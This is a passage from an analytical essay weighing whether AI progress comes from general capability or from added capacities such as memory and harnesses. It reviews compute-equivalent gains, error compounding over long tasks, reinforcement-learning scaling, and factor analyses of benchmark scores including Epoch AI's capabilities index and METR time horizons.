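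These numbers do not measure general usefulness. Davidson and colleagues point out that an enhancement often helps in one area, while more training compute helps almost everywhere. Training on human feedback had a gain of over 3,900 at following instructions but none on many other language benchmarks. For the Minerva model, carefully cleaned mathematical data plus a majority vote among its answers had an extrapolated gain of 1.2 million on one benchmark. Davidson and colleagues say that some of the extrapolated estimates look implausibly high.

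Such numbers arise because when more training compute barely raises a score, any other improvement to that score looks enormous in units of compute. The extreme case is a question about a meeting held yesterday. No amount of earlier training would provide the answer, but a file of minutes would, so the file's compute-equivalent gain is infinite. This shows that training compute can't produce every improvement, which is part of what the added-capacities view claims, but it doesn't make the file a great advance in AI.

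### Substitutes and complements

Two inputs are substitutes when either can make up for a lack of the other, like gas and electricity for heating. They are complements when having more of one makes the other more valuable, like printers and ink. This table uses invented figures to show how many month-long projects, out of 100, an agent finishes with and without a good system of notes.

| Invented example | No notes | Good notes |
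|---|---|---|
| Weaker model | 20 | 40 |
| Stronger model | 40 | 45 if substitutes, 80 if complements |

In both cases, the notes help the weaker model finish 20 more projects, as many as switching to the stronger model would add. If the notes and the stronger model are substitutes, the stronger model finishes only 5 more with the notes, because it already handles most of the problems they would solve. If they are complements, it finishes 40 more, because it can do much more with the same information.

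Suppose a company makes both improvements and wants to divide the credit. If the improvements are substitutes, whichever it makes first adds 20 projects and the other adds 5. If they are complements, the first adds 20 and the second adds 40. Neither order is the correct one, so there is no single answer to what share of the progress came from the notes.

The invented example also shows that compute-equivalent gain, when estimated on one size of model, can't distinguish the two cases. In both, the notes bring the weaker model up to the level of the stronger one, so the measured gain is the same. But a developer who already has the stronger model would get eight times as much from the notes in one case as in the other.

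Real studies often leave out one of the four cells. Davidson and colleagues report results for AlphaCode, a system that writes programs for coding competitions. A model with a billion weights solved 6.7% of problems without a set of enhancements and 12.2% with them. A model with 300 million weights solved 7.5% with the enhancements, but the paper gives no figure for it without them, so these results don't show which model benefited more.

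Some evidence suggests that added capacities complement capability. Davidson and colleagues report that step-by-step prompting usually helps larger models more, and that many enhancements work only once a model is big enough. Other evidence suggests that added capacities can substitute for capability. AlphaCode's small model, given a million attempts per problem, beat a model with about 30 times as many weights that was given only a thousand, so extra attempts partly replaced extra training. Aschenbrenner cites a similar result for the board game Hex, where about 16 times as much computation during play made up for a tenfold cut in training.

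The same capacity probably complements intelligence at some times and substitutes for it at others. A model that can't write a sensible summary gets nothing from a notes file. A somewhat better model gets a lot, and a model that can keep the whole job in its context window may hardly need the file until the jobs get longer. An easy benchmark will also make almost any two inputs look misleadingly like substitutes, because if the stronger model already scores 95%, notes can't add more than 5 points.

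Much of the disagreement between the scaling view and the added-capacities view can be framed as whether better models and added capacities are substitutes or complements. If a better model can substitute for memory or a harness, developers can keep scaling, and the only question is which option costs less. If they are complements and memory is in short supply, scaling will produce smaller and smaller gains on long tasks until memory improves.

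### What drives algorithmic progress

The same difficulty arises within Aschenbrenner's effective compute. An essay in Epoch AI's newsletter reviews estimates of how quickly the training compute needed for a given level of capability is falling. The estimates range from a factor of about 1.1 to a factor of 300 per year. The author's best guess is a factor of 10, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50, but he warns that his guess could easily change.

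He also doubts that clever new algorithms explain most of it. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart. If efficiency had grown tenfold every year, the newer model's methods would be about a million times as efficient, yet the two models have broadly similar designs. He suggests two other explanations.

Better data is one source of progress. Developers have moved from training on raw web pages to training on heavily filtered text and on text that other models generate for a particular purpose. DistilBERT, an early example of a small model trained to imitate a larger one, kept 97% of the larger model's performance and took 3% as much compute to train.

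The other explanation is that some inventions help more at larger scales. The 2025 paper *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient in small training runs and 26 times as efficient in runs 30 times larger. If the trend continued to the largest runs of recent years, the transformer would be more than 20,000 times as efficient. But the largest experiments were at least 100,000 times smaller than those runs, and the essay's author calls the extrapolation heroic.

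If this is right, compute and algorithms are complements, and multiplying separate estimates of their contributions counts some of the progress twice. The importance of data is another reason not to equate effective compute with intelligence. Data for one kind of task could make a model better at that task without helping much with others, so some of what looks like growth in general capability may be a large collection of separately taught skills.

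### Small errors over long tasks

Agency might not have to be added separately, because a model that makes fewer mistakes can work for longer before one of them ruins the job. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula for this relationship.

Suppose that a model gets each step right with probability p, whatever happened on earlier steps, and that a single mistake makes the task fail. It gets two steps right with probability p × p, and H steps with probability p^H. To find the longest task that it finishes with probability s, set p^H equal to s. Taking logarithms gives H × ln(p) = ln(s), so

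H = ln(s) / ln(p)

A model that is 99% accurate on each step has a 50% chance of completing a task of about 69 steps. At 99.9% accuracy, it has the same chance of completing one of about 693 steps.

| Accuracy on each step | Steps, succeeding half the time | Steps, succeeding nine times in ten |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 1 |
| 99% | 69 | 10 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 105 |

One of the best arguments for the scaling view is that small gains in accuracy let a model complete much longer tasks. A model that improves from 99% to 99.9% accuracy on each step can complete tasks ten times as long without an added memory or planner, even though the gain looks trivial on a benchmark of short questions. Sinha and colleagues therefore argue that investment in larger models could be worthwhile even when short tests show diminishing returns.

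The improvement is harder to achieve than the percentages suggest. When p is close to 1, the task length H is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate, so a tenfold increase in length requires a tenfold cut in errors. The formula doesn't show how hard that cut is to make. If each tenfold cut takes far more compute than the last, task length could still grow slowly.

Sinha and colleagues tested the idea with a task that needs almost no intelligence. They gave models a list of five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. On each turn they named a word, and the model had to find its number and add it to a running total. The model had all the knowledge it needed and was told what to do at every step, so it could fail only by not carrying out the plan correctly. All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn, but by the 15th, even the best of the first group tested,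 with 32 billion weights, had less than an even chance of having made no mistakes. Larger models lasted longer, although later turns required no more knowledge or intelligence than the first.

The experiment also showed that errors are not independent. When the researchers inserted wrong totals into the record of earlier turns, models made more mistakes on later turns. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. A model trained to continue text in the most likely way will tend to continue a record full of errors with more errors. Larger models were just as susceptible. This effect lowers accuracy as a task goes on, so the simple formula overestimates how long the model's runs will be.

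Reasoning models trained with reinforcement learning did not have this problem. Their accuracy on turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer in the context was wrong. Prompting an ordinary model to reason step by step did not have the same effect. Deleting earlier turns from an ordinary model's context helped, and a harness can do that without changing the weights.

The assumption that a single mistake is fatal errs in the other direction. A programmer who breaks something can run the tests, see the failure and fix it. If an agent is 99% accurate on each step but catches and repairs nine out of ten of its mistakes, its effective error rate falls from 1% to 0.1%, and the formula gives 693 steps instead of 69. A good set of tests in the harness would then help as much as switching to a model that makes a tenth as many errors. So the argument supports improving reliability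 in general, and supports scaling only if that is the best way to improve it.

The steps in real work also differ in difficulty. If one step depends on something a colleague mentioned in March, and the agent has no record of it, the agent may have almost no chance of getting that step right. The project would then almost certainly fail, even if the agent got the other 692 steps right. Sinha and colleagues accept that their task leaves out much of what makes real work difficult, and they regard success on it as necessary but not sufficient for long jobs.

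### From the harness into the weights

A capacity that starts outside the model can later be trained into it. Step-by-step reasoning began as a trick in which users asked an existing model to think before it answered. Developers then trained the reasoning models of late 2024 to work this way, and the trained version was much better. On the adding task, DeepSeek-V3 failed within a few steps when it had to answer immediately, while DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model built from it, managed more than 100 steps in a single turn.

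Tool use followed a similar path. A programmer can write a wrapper that spots a sum in the model's output and sends it to a calculator. Toolformer, the five-tool system in the table above, instead learned from examples when to call each tool. This took about 0.1% as much compute as the model's original training. By 2025 AI companies were paying for practice environments in which models learned to operate a web browser or build a financial model in Excel. Training put the skill of using these tools into the models' weights, but the tools themselves are still separate software.

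Note-taking has moved only partly from the harness into the model. At first, the harness controlled when to save a summary and clear the context window. In November 2025, OpenAI presented GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a programming model trained to compress its own history as the window filled up and then continue in a fresh one. But the notes are usually still stored in files. Aschenbrenner observed in 2024 that people turn what they have just read into lasting skill through practice, and that developers had no equivalent way to move what a model learns in its context window into its weights.

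Richard Sutton, now a leading advocate of the new-learner view, offered a general explanation for this kind of change in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*. He argued that AI researchers repeatedly try to build their own understanding of a problem into their programs. This helps at first, but general methods that can use more and more computation eventually do better. In chess and Go, for example, programs that relied on massive search and on learning overtook those that encoded expert players' judgement. A harness contains a lot of human judgement about how to work, such as when to plan and what to write down, and much of it will be temporary if Sutton is right.

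Some harnesses are consistent with the lesson because they are mainly a way to search, and Sutton named search and learning as the two methods that keep improving with more computation. AlphaCode's million attempts per problem are an example. The lesson doesn't favour language models in particular, because a model that stops learning when its training ends can't use the second method once it is deployed. This is roughly Sutton's complaint about present systems.

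This movement makes it harder to say which kind of progress has occurred. In 2022, step-by-step reasoning was an enhancement applied to an unchanged model. Two years later it was part of the model and raised its scores in mathematics, science and programming together. By the definition of general capability used here, an added capacity had become more intelligence. Anyone who looks only at the scores of finished models will credit general capability for improvements that began as a prompting technique.

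Some information can't easily move from external memory into a model's weights. Many customers share the same weights, so training one firm's client list into them would risk exposing it to the others, unless each firm had its own version. Logs that people need to inspect also have to exist outside the model. A model can learn to keep good records, but the records themselves will probably remain external as long as companies share models. External memory therefore has a lasting role even if the scaling view is mostly right.

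### Why teach so many skills separately?

In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel argues that if models will soon learn on the job as people do, AI companies are wasting money by teaching them so many skills in advance, such as using browsers and spreadsheets in practice environments. If models won't, he argues, AGI is not close, because human employees don't need to rehearse every piece of software they might use.

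Patel describes a dinner with a biologist who spent part of her time deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a type of immune cell. An AI researcher there said that image classification was a textbook problem and that a model could easily be trained for it. Patel thinks the need for this training is the problem, because the laboratory prepares slides in its own way and the next small task would need another dataset and another round of training. He thinks human workers are valuable because nobody has to do this for each of their tasks.

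Patel finds it implausible that companies only need to automate AI research and then let millions of automated researchers work out how to make machines learn. He argues that systems without a child's ability to learn are unlikely to solve a problem that people have failed to solve for most of a century. He adds that an automated AI researcher doesn't need to make PowerPoint slides, so companies that train models to make them must expect to need the skill for something else.

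The first part of this answer is fairly weak. People design aircraft without being able to fly, and a system might discover a learning method that it can't use. The second part shows less than Patel supposes. Companies teach models to make slides because customers will pay for slides now, which could be sensible even if the companies expected the training to be obsolete in two years.

A better reply is that even if a model could learn to use a browser on the job, it is more efficient to teach it once and copy the result to every user. Patel agrees about browsers and terminals, but answers that most jobs also require company-specific skills, which models have no robust and efficient way to learn. This seems right, but he has in effect conceded that advance training and learning on the job are complementary, because each suits a different kind of skill.

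Patel's own essay also suggests the reply that the dilemma works only if models either can or can't learn on the job. He expects continual learning to arrive gradually, much as learning within the context window has improved since GPT-3. If he is right, there will be a long period in which models learn on the job a little, and advance training will be worth paying for throughout it.

The remaining disagreement is over whether practice on many gradable tasks will carry over to new ones. *A Bear Case*, a sceptic's online essay, predicts that reinforcement learning will not generalise meaningfully beyond fields where answers are easy to check. If it doesn't, each new skill will still need its own environment, and Patel's description of the biologist's laboratory will apply to most workplaces.

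### Scaling the harness or scaling reinforcement learning

A developer who doubts that training can supply these capacities might put more effort into the harness. Gu (2026), in *From Model Scaling to System Scaling*, argues that once models are capable enough, many further gains on long tasks depend on the system around them. He describes an agent's performance over a long task as a function of six things:

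- the model's reasoning
- its store of memories
- the selection of what goes into the context window
- the choice of tools and helper agents
- the loop that runs the whole process
- the checks on its actions

Larger models mainly improve the first, and better harnesses improve the other five. Gu cites research in which giving an agent a new interface to its computer raised its programming scores without changing the model.

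His most useful argument is that storing memories is cheap, but deciding what to keep, what to discard and when to trust an old entry is hard. A bigger context window doesn't solve this, because models often fail to use information in the middle of a long text. A file full of outdated notes can also do more harm than having no file.

Gu claims that the harness will matter as much as the model, but he does not show this. His function has no formula, and he presents it as a way to organise the subject. He also says that better reasoning can compensate for badly chosen context, and vice versa, so the two are partly substitutes. If so, some of the gains from a better harness will shrink as models improve. Gu has some stake in the answer because he built a harness, CheetahClaws. Still, his framework is testable, because an experimenter can change or switch off most of its parts while keeping the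 model fixed.

The case for the harness would be stronger if training were running into trouble. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord argues that one kind of training, reinforcement learning, is. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, he used OpenAI's published charts for its reasoning models to compare spending computation on more reinforcement learning with spending it on longer reasoning when the model answers. He found that a developer typically needs 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning to match the benefit of 100 times as much reasoning.

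Ord then estimates what it would take to match the step from one GPT generation to the next, which used about 100 times as much pretraining compute. Earlier research suggests that a model would have to reason for about 1,000 times as long to gain as much. Reinforcement learning needs twice as many factors of ten as longer reasoning does, so it would take about a million times as much compute. Developers could make large increases in reinforcement learning at first because they started from so little. Ord expects further large increases to become impractical soon, which would leave longer reasoning as the main source of gains and make each answer more expensive.

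The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, also by Ord, gives a reason for this. In pretraining, a model gets feedback on every token, but in reinforcement learning on a long task, it might generate a million tokens and then learn only whether it passed or failed, which is at most one bit of information. The problem gets worse as tasks become longer and more independent. On this argument, sustained agency should be among the capacities that take the most compute to train into a model.

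Information per token is an imperfect measure of value, however. Most of what pretraining teaches about the next word has little to do with finishing a project, and a single bit about whether the project worked may be worth much more. In Sinha and colleagues' experiment, models trained with reinforcement learning stopped repeating their own errors, which neither greater size nor a prompt to reason had achieved. Someone comparing benchmark curves could easily miss such a change.

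Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls quickly, and that there is little public data on reinforcement learning. Results since then partly support both sides. OpenAI's October mathematics results relied on the kind of long, expensive reasoning that Ord expected. But OpenAI also reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scores better than its predecessor at a much lower cost per task. If these figures are accurate, buyers are not facing the steadily rising costs that Ord's argument suggests.

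Ord could still be right about the slope. His estimate describes what happens when a developer does more of the same training, while better data or methods can lower costs. Epoch AI's essay on algorithmic progress notes that capabilities rose over the preceding year without much growth in training compute, and suggests that better data probably explains this. Separating these effects would require comparing models trained with different amounts of reinforcement learning but otherwise identical methods. AI companies may have run such comparisons, but they publish too little about their training for outsiders to check.

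## Statistical studies: whether benchmark scores rise together

AI companies rarely publish matched training runs, but they do publish test scores, and outside organisations publish many more. If progress comes mainly from general capability, a model that beats its rivals at mathematics should usually also beat them at law questions, programming and office work. If models have many separate abilities, one could improve a lot while the others stay the same. Since 2023, several researchers have investigated this question by analysing benchmark scores with methods that psychologists developed for human intelligence tests.

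### How to look for a general factor

The data form a table with a row for each model and a column for each test. The correlation between two columns is 1 if one score rises in a straight line with the other, −1 if it falls in a straight line, and 0 if there is no such trend. A correlation matrix lists this number for every pair of tests. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, so the correlations are positive. He proposed that a single general intelligence explains this.

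Principal component analysis first puts the tests on a common scale. The first component is the weighted total of the scores that spreads the models out most. The second accounts for as much of the remaining variation as possible, and so on until there are as many components as tests. Each component's eigenvalue measures how much variation it accounts for, and the eigenvalues add up to the number of tests.

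If two tests have a correlation of 0.8, the eigenvalues are 1.8 and 0.2, so the first component accounts for 90% of the variance. If the correlation is zero, both eigenvalues are 1 and each component accounts for half. A first component with half the variance therefore doesn't indicate a common pattern when there are two tests, but it indicates a strong one when there are forty. Factor analysis is a closely related method that sets aside variation specific to a single test. In either method, a dimension is called a general factor if it accounts for much more of the variance than any other and all the tests have positive weights on it.

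David Krakauer of the Santa Fe Institute uses a formula that condenses the eigenvalues into one number, the effective dimensionality. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, defines it for K tests as

d = (λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λ_K)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + … + λ_K²)

where each λ is an eigenvalue. The result is 1 if a single component accounts for everything and K if all the components matter equally.

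Krakauer applied the method to 19 models, from Llama 2 in July 2023 to the early reasoning models, using their scores on five tests of general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, programming and graduate-level science. The eigenvalues were 4.50, 0.35, 0.10, 0.05 and 0.03. The square of their sum (25.30) divided by the sum of their squares (20.39) is about 1.24. Krakauer reports 1.23, and rounding probably explains the difference. This result means that the five tests together gave little more information about how these 19 models differed than a single test would have.

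### How many factors there are

The largest early study, *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2024), found much the same. It analysed 591 models from a public repository, after removing thousands of near-copies. Every correlation among the 12 test scores was positive, averaging 0.73, and a general factor accounted for about 66% of the variance. A single dimension described these models better than it describes people, for whom the average correlation is usually 0.45 to 0.50 and the general factor accounts for 40 to 50% of the variance.

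The choice of tests explains some of this. Nine of the 12 scores came from sections of the same multiple-choice exam, MMLU, and no test measured spatial ability. Models also don't get tired or distracted, so their scores contain less noise than human scores. Ilić and Gignac left open whether their factor is intelligence or only achievement, meaning how much a model has already learned. Half the models had about 7 billion weights or fewer, very small by current standards.

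More recent models show a similar pattern. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) found that one factor accounted for 75% of the variance in 156 models' scores on ten widely used benchmarks. They saw this partly as a problem with the benchmarks, many of which seem to measure the same thing.

They therefore gave ten models three tests that psychologists use on people. The models' average scores on these tests correlated at 0.86 with their average scores on standard benchmarks. For one test, which asks for the missing piece of a visual pattern, the correlation was only 0.09. Ten models are too few to rule out a true correlation of 0.6, so the low correlation is at most a hint that some visual reasoning falls outside the general factor.

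In another test, which is relevant to memory, the player searches boxes for hidden tokens and tries not to reopen a box without reason. People had trouble remembering their moves, scoring about 0.90 from memory and 0.98 with a record of them. The models always had the full record, yet several scored near zero on the harder version with images. Haznitrama and colleagues added automatic notes about the state of the game to some versions, but these made no significant difference on average. Better memory would not fix the models' problem, because they had trouble using information they had already been given.

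Other studies have found more factors. In 2023 Ryan Burnell and colleagues found three in the scores of 29 models and interpreted them as reasoning, comprehension and language modelling. The ADeLe Team, a group of researchers who grade test questions by the abilities they demand, thinks such studies disagree mainly because they use narrow collections of tests and because the population of models changes. Factor analysis also can't detect an ability that every model has, or that no model has, because such an ability explains none of the variation in scores.

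Even a strong general factor can't show that lasting memory will come with general capability if no model in the sample has it. When Hendrycks and colleagues scored GPT-4 and GPT-5 on long-term memory storage, both got zero, and scores that are all zero can't correlate with anything. The same problem applies to embodiment, because none of these benchmarks requires a body.

Model size may also create some of the general factor. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, examined 4,395 models on 19 short reasoning tasks and found an average correlation of 0.64 between tasks. When he subtracted the score expected from each model's number of weights, the average fell to 0.48. His analysis suggested five factors before this adjustment and six after it.

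Kearns argues that the dominant factor in earlier studies is largely a stand-in for size. His own figures support a weaker claim, because the correlation among models of equal expected performance is still substantial at 0.48, about as high as the usual figure for people. Size is also only part of scale. Two models with the same number of weights may have learned from very different amounts of text, so some of the remaining correlation could still be due to training compute.

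### A weaker second dimension

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* is the analysis most relevant to agency. It covers benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores. The first principal component accounted for about half the variance in scores. Its weights were all positive and fairly similar, for tests as different as graduate science questions, programming and computer-aided design.

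The second component gave positive weights to tests in which a model operates a computer, does office work or builds a factory in a video game. It gave negative weights to two vision tests and to the hardest tier of FrontierMath. On seeing these weights, a colleague of the essay's author said, "it's Claude". The models' scores on this component supported him, since the five highest were all Anthropic's and the five lowest were all OpenAI's.

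A model's agency could therefore differ somewhat from what its general capability would predict, and the difference matched Anthropic's known emphasis on programming agents. The evidence is thin, however, because the component was only slightly larger than random data would produce. Epoch AI also filled in many missing scores using those of similar models, which may have made the dominant pattern look tidier than it was.

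| Study | Models | Tests | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | Language and reasoning tasks | Three factors |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | One general factor, 66% of variance, and a weaker one for knowledge and reading |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 | Five or six factors |
| Epoch AI | Those with at least 8 scores | Benchmarks since 2023 | One large component, about 50%, and a borderline second |
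| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | One factor, 75% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | One component, 90% |

The percentages are not directly comparable, since the share depends on the number of tests and how similar they are. Another Epoch AI analysis avoids this problem by comparing benchmarks in pairs. It uses rank correlations, which depend only on how the models rank on each test. The median correlation was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. If a model's skills were mostly separate, the second figure should be far lower than the first.

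Epoch AI warns that some pairs of benchmarks had only a few models in common, and that a wide range of release dates raises correlations. Almost any benchmark will rank a model from 2025 above one from 2019. That alone will make scores correlate across benchmarks that include both, even if the benchmarks rank this year's models differently.

### Whether reasoning models split the factor

Krakauer argues that the general factor has begun to weaken. He grouped models by release period and analysed each group separately, using four of his tests. For eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024, the first component accounted for 92% of the variance in scores. The share fell to 80% for seven models from the next six months, and to 64% for four models from September 2024 onwards, when reasoning models arrived. On this reading, abilities improved together while developers were mainly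 building bigger models, and diverged once developers began to train models for long reasoning.

A sample of four models is too small to support that conclusion. Four points can vary in at most three independent directions, so one direction will always account for a large share of the variance. With random scores for four models on four tests, the first component would account for more than half the variance on average. The 64% could therefore reflect a moderately strong general factor or none at all. The 92% is well above what chance would give for eight models, so the earlier general factor is probably real. Krakauer himself says the two-factor structure in the last group can't be confirmed statistically.

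The tests were also becoming too easy. When every new model scores above 90%, the differences between their scores are small and depend heavily on a few faulty or ambiguous questions. Correlations between tests then fall even if the underlying abilities are as closely linked as before.

When Krakauer instead added models one at a time in order of release and kept all the earlier ones, the first component's share never fell below 90%. This method has the opposite weakness, because the oldest and newest models are so far apart. To correct for this, he estimated the upward trend on each of the five tests and analysed how far each model stood above or below it. The first component's share then fell from 90% to 77%, and all ten correlations remained positive. So the passage of time explains part of the general factor, but models that do well for their date on one test still tend to do well for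 their date on the others.

Krakauer also removed the first component and examined the remaining variation. Competition mathematics and graduate science were still positively correlated, as were school arithmetic and programming, but the correlations between those pairs were mostly negative. Much of that negative pattern is automatic. If five tests have nearly equal weights in the first component, each model's remaining scores must roughly cancel out, which forces an average correlation of about −0.25. He found −0.24, so the average isn't evidence that models trade one kind of skill for another, though the two clusters may be informative.

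### The deep and contingent readings

A strong general factor can arise in two ways, which Epoch AI calls "deep" and "contingent". In the deep case, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, and developers can only raise that ability. In the contingent case, models have many independent abilities that each take separate work to improve, but developers pay to improve them together because customers want all of them.

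AI systems have sometimes gained a single skill and sometimes gained many together. AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program for the board game Go, played better than any person but could do nothing else. Early language models learned to predict ordinary web text and then outperformed specialised programs on many language tasks that nobody had trained them for.

Suppose one company discovers a training method that improves reasoning in general, and its scores in law and programming both rise by ten points. Another company hires lawyers and programmers to write training exercises in their own fields, and its scores rise by the same amounts. The two companies add identical rows to the table of scores, so no statistical method can determine from the scores alone how each company achieved its gains.

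Adjusting for release date or model size doesn't solve this. A company with more money can buy more legal and coding exercises than a rival in the same month, so its models would do better in both fields than other models of the same date or size. The deep reading predicts the correlations that Krakauer and Kearns found after their adjustments, but the contingent reading can explain them too.

Epoch AI considers the separate component for agentic tasks slight evidence for the contingent reading, because Anthropic's focus on programming agents did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. It gives more weight to the money developers spend on specialised practice environments. That evidence isn't conclusive either, since companies may buy the environments hoping that practice on many tasks produces a general skill.

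Epoch AI proposes testing this by finding a benchmark that measures something unusual, which developers have not trained for, and checking whether it correlates with the general factor. If the deep reading is right, it should. But outsiders don't know what the training data contained, so they can't be sure what is unusual for a model. Benchmarks on which the best models do badly also attract more attention, which could bias the choice.

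WeirdML, a benchmark of odd machine-learning problems, comes fairly close to what the test requires. A model gets five attempts to submit working code and has no outside tools. In the component analysis, its weight on general capability was 0.26, about the same as for well-known tests of science and programming, so models that do well on other benchmarks tend to do well on WeirdML too.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that progress on three other measures sped up when reasoning models arrived, but that a single straight line best fitted WeirdML scores over time. Developers may not have aimed their reinforcement learning at problems with limits as tight as WeirdML's, which could explain the difference. If so, the general factor kept raising WeirdML scores at the old rate, but the extra gains from the new training did not carry over. That would support a position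 between the two readings. However, WeirdML has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so a change of pace would be easy to miss.

The ADeLe Team instead chooses the abilities in advance. It rates how much each question demands of 18 abilities, such as attention, reasoning and knowledge of particular sciences, and then estimates the level of each that a model can handle. The team used these profiles to predict which questions 15 models would get right. About 85% of the time, the predictions for GPT-4o on unfamiliar tasks ranked a question it answered correctly above one it got wrong. None of the models was released much later than 2024. The approach could help decide between the two readings, because if the deep reading is right, 18 ability scores should predict new results hardly better than a single score.

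### Whether agency rises with the rest

Two measures now dominate public discussion of AI progress, and comparing them is the most direct statistical check on whether agency comes with general capability. One is Epoch AI's combined benchmark scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which uses a formula from the theory of educational testing:

expected score = σ(a × (C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

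C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. If C equals D, the expected score is 50%. If a is 1, a model should score 73% when C is one unit above D, and 88% when C is two units above D. A computer finds the values of C, D and a that best fit all the known scores, which makes it possible to compare two models that were never tested on the same benchmark. Epoch AI then rescales the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets 130 and GPT-5 gets 150. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra had a score of 167, and Epoch AI estimated that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024.

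METR measures something closer to agency. Its time horizon is the length of task, in the working time of a skilled person, that a model completes half the time. METR has people do the tasks to see how long they take, runs models on the same tasks, and fits a curve with the same shape as Epoch AI's:

chance of success = σ(b × (log h − log t))

Here t is the time a person needs, b is the steepness of the curve, and h is the model's horizon. When t equals h, the chance of success is 50%. METR estimates a horizon of about 4.9 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. In January METR put the horizon's doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, though a correction in March lowered the estimated horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

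METR's suite has too few long tasks to measure the newest models well, and METR considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable. The tasks are also mostly self-contained programming, machine learning and computer security problems with clear goals, so a 12-hour horizon doesn't mean that a model can replace a colleague for one and a half working days. The time horizon measures persistence and error correction much better than it measures learning on the job.

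The two measures have moved together. Epoch AI found that the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics benchmarks all sped up at about the time reasoning models appeared. Each jumped once and then rose roughly two to three times as fast as it had for earlier models. This is expected on the scaling view, since better reasoning should also mean fewer ruinous mistakes on a long task.

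The agreement has limits as evidence. Epoch AI notes that these measures focus on mathematics and programming, where computers can check answers and developers have done most of their reinforcement learning. Several changes, including longer reasoning and heavier reinforcement learning, also came within a few months of each other, and some of that training may have taught models agency directly. The time horizon and the mathematics index could have risen together because developers funded work on both.

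Comparisons with people show more clearly that a single scale of ability cannot account for how both people and models score on different tests. Most adults solve simple visual puzzles almost perfectly but do little better than chance on graduate-level science questions, while many models do well on the science questions and poorly on the puzzles.

A late-summer 2026 extension of the index therefore estimates four abilities and includes groups of people, from average adults to committees of experts. The abilities correspond roughly to abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge, agentic work and older question-answering tests. The best models score above every human group on scientific knowledge. On abstract puzzles they are probably above the average person but below experts. On agentic work they are about as good as a skilled generalist.

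Agentic work has its own dimension here, as it did in the weaker component of Epoch AI's analysis. The finding of four abilities is tentative, because only 6% of the possible scores existed, and repeated runs produced the same four only after the modellers assumed that experts are at least as good as generalists at everything and that each new version of a model tends to improve on the last. Even then, four of the ten runs placed the human groups differently, mostly on agentic work, where few people have taken the tests.

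### Whether the scales have meaningful units

The ECI and METR's time horizon seem to grow differently mostly because of the choice of axis. On a linear scale, the ECI rises in a fairly straight line while the time horizon curves sharply upward. But METR's formula contains the logarithm of the horizon, and on a logarithmic scale the horizon also rises in fairly straight stretches. The contrast is therefore little reason to think that intelligence is growing steadily while agency grows exponentially, a pattern that would favour the added-capacities view.

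A scale has meaningful units if equal steps always represent equal amounts of the thing measured. The Celsius scale meets this condition, but exam marks usually don't. Going from 40% to 50% on a mathematics exam might take a week's revision, while going from 90% to 100% might take a year. This condition matters for any claim about how fast AI is improving, or how much of the improvement came from a particular source.

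Time horizons have real units, in that ten hours is twice as long as five, but those units measure task length rather than capability. Between two versions of Claude Opus, the horizon rose from 4.9 to 12 hours, a larger increase than the entire rise from zero to 4.9. If capability were proportional to the horizon, a few months of work on one model would have added more capability than all previous work in computing. More plausibly, the time people need for a task grows much faster than its difficulty, so modest improvements in skill produce large increases in the horizon.

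The units of the ECI depend on Epoch AI's formula, which assumes that scores on every benchmark follow the same S-shaped curve, differing only in position and steepness. Other S-shaped curves could fit the scores about as well and would space the models differently. The scale also shifts as researchers add new models and benchmarks, which is one of the ADeLe Team's objections to it.

The same problem affects the apparent acceleration in 2024. At about that time, researchers introduced many new benchmarks for mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning, which reasoning models were good at. METR's suite similarly combines a set of very short tasks with a set of longer ones. If the newer or longer tests separate models more sharply, steady progress will look faster on both measures at once when models reach those tests. The formulas are meant to correct for this, but they can only if their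 assumption about the curves is right. Agreement between the two measures may therefore be weaker evidence of a real acceleration than it appears.

Rates of progress in different fields are hard to compare for the same reason. In Krakauer's data, scores rose by about 34 percentage points a year in competition mathematics and 9 in general knowledge. The gap could mean that models improved nearly four times as fast at mathematics, or that scores on the knowledge test were already near their ceiling.

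Some of the statistical findings hold despite this objection. Rank correlations need no units, so the finding that benchmarks in different fields rank models similarly still stands. So does the mismatch between people and models on puzzles and science questions, which depends only on who does better. But a statement such as "60% of recent progress came from general capability and 40% from agency" can't be justified, because nobody has a unit in which to add the two together. An experimenter who wants to compare a better model with a better memory needs to count something that matters in its own right, such as how many jobs the system finishes, how many errors a person has to correct, or what each finished job costs.

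## Controlled experiments: one model with different harnesses

The most direct way to compare the effects of a better model and a better harness is to run an older and a newer model on the same tasks, each in a plain and a richer harness. The best-known attempt used ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of puzzle games on which scores in 2026 varied greatly with both the model and the harness.

### Games without instructions

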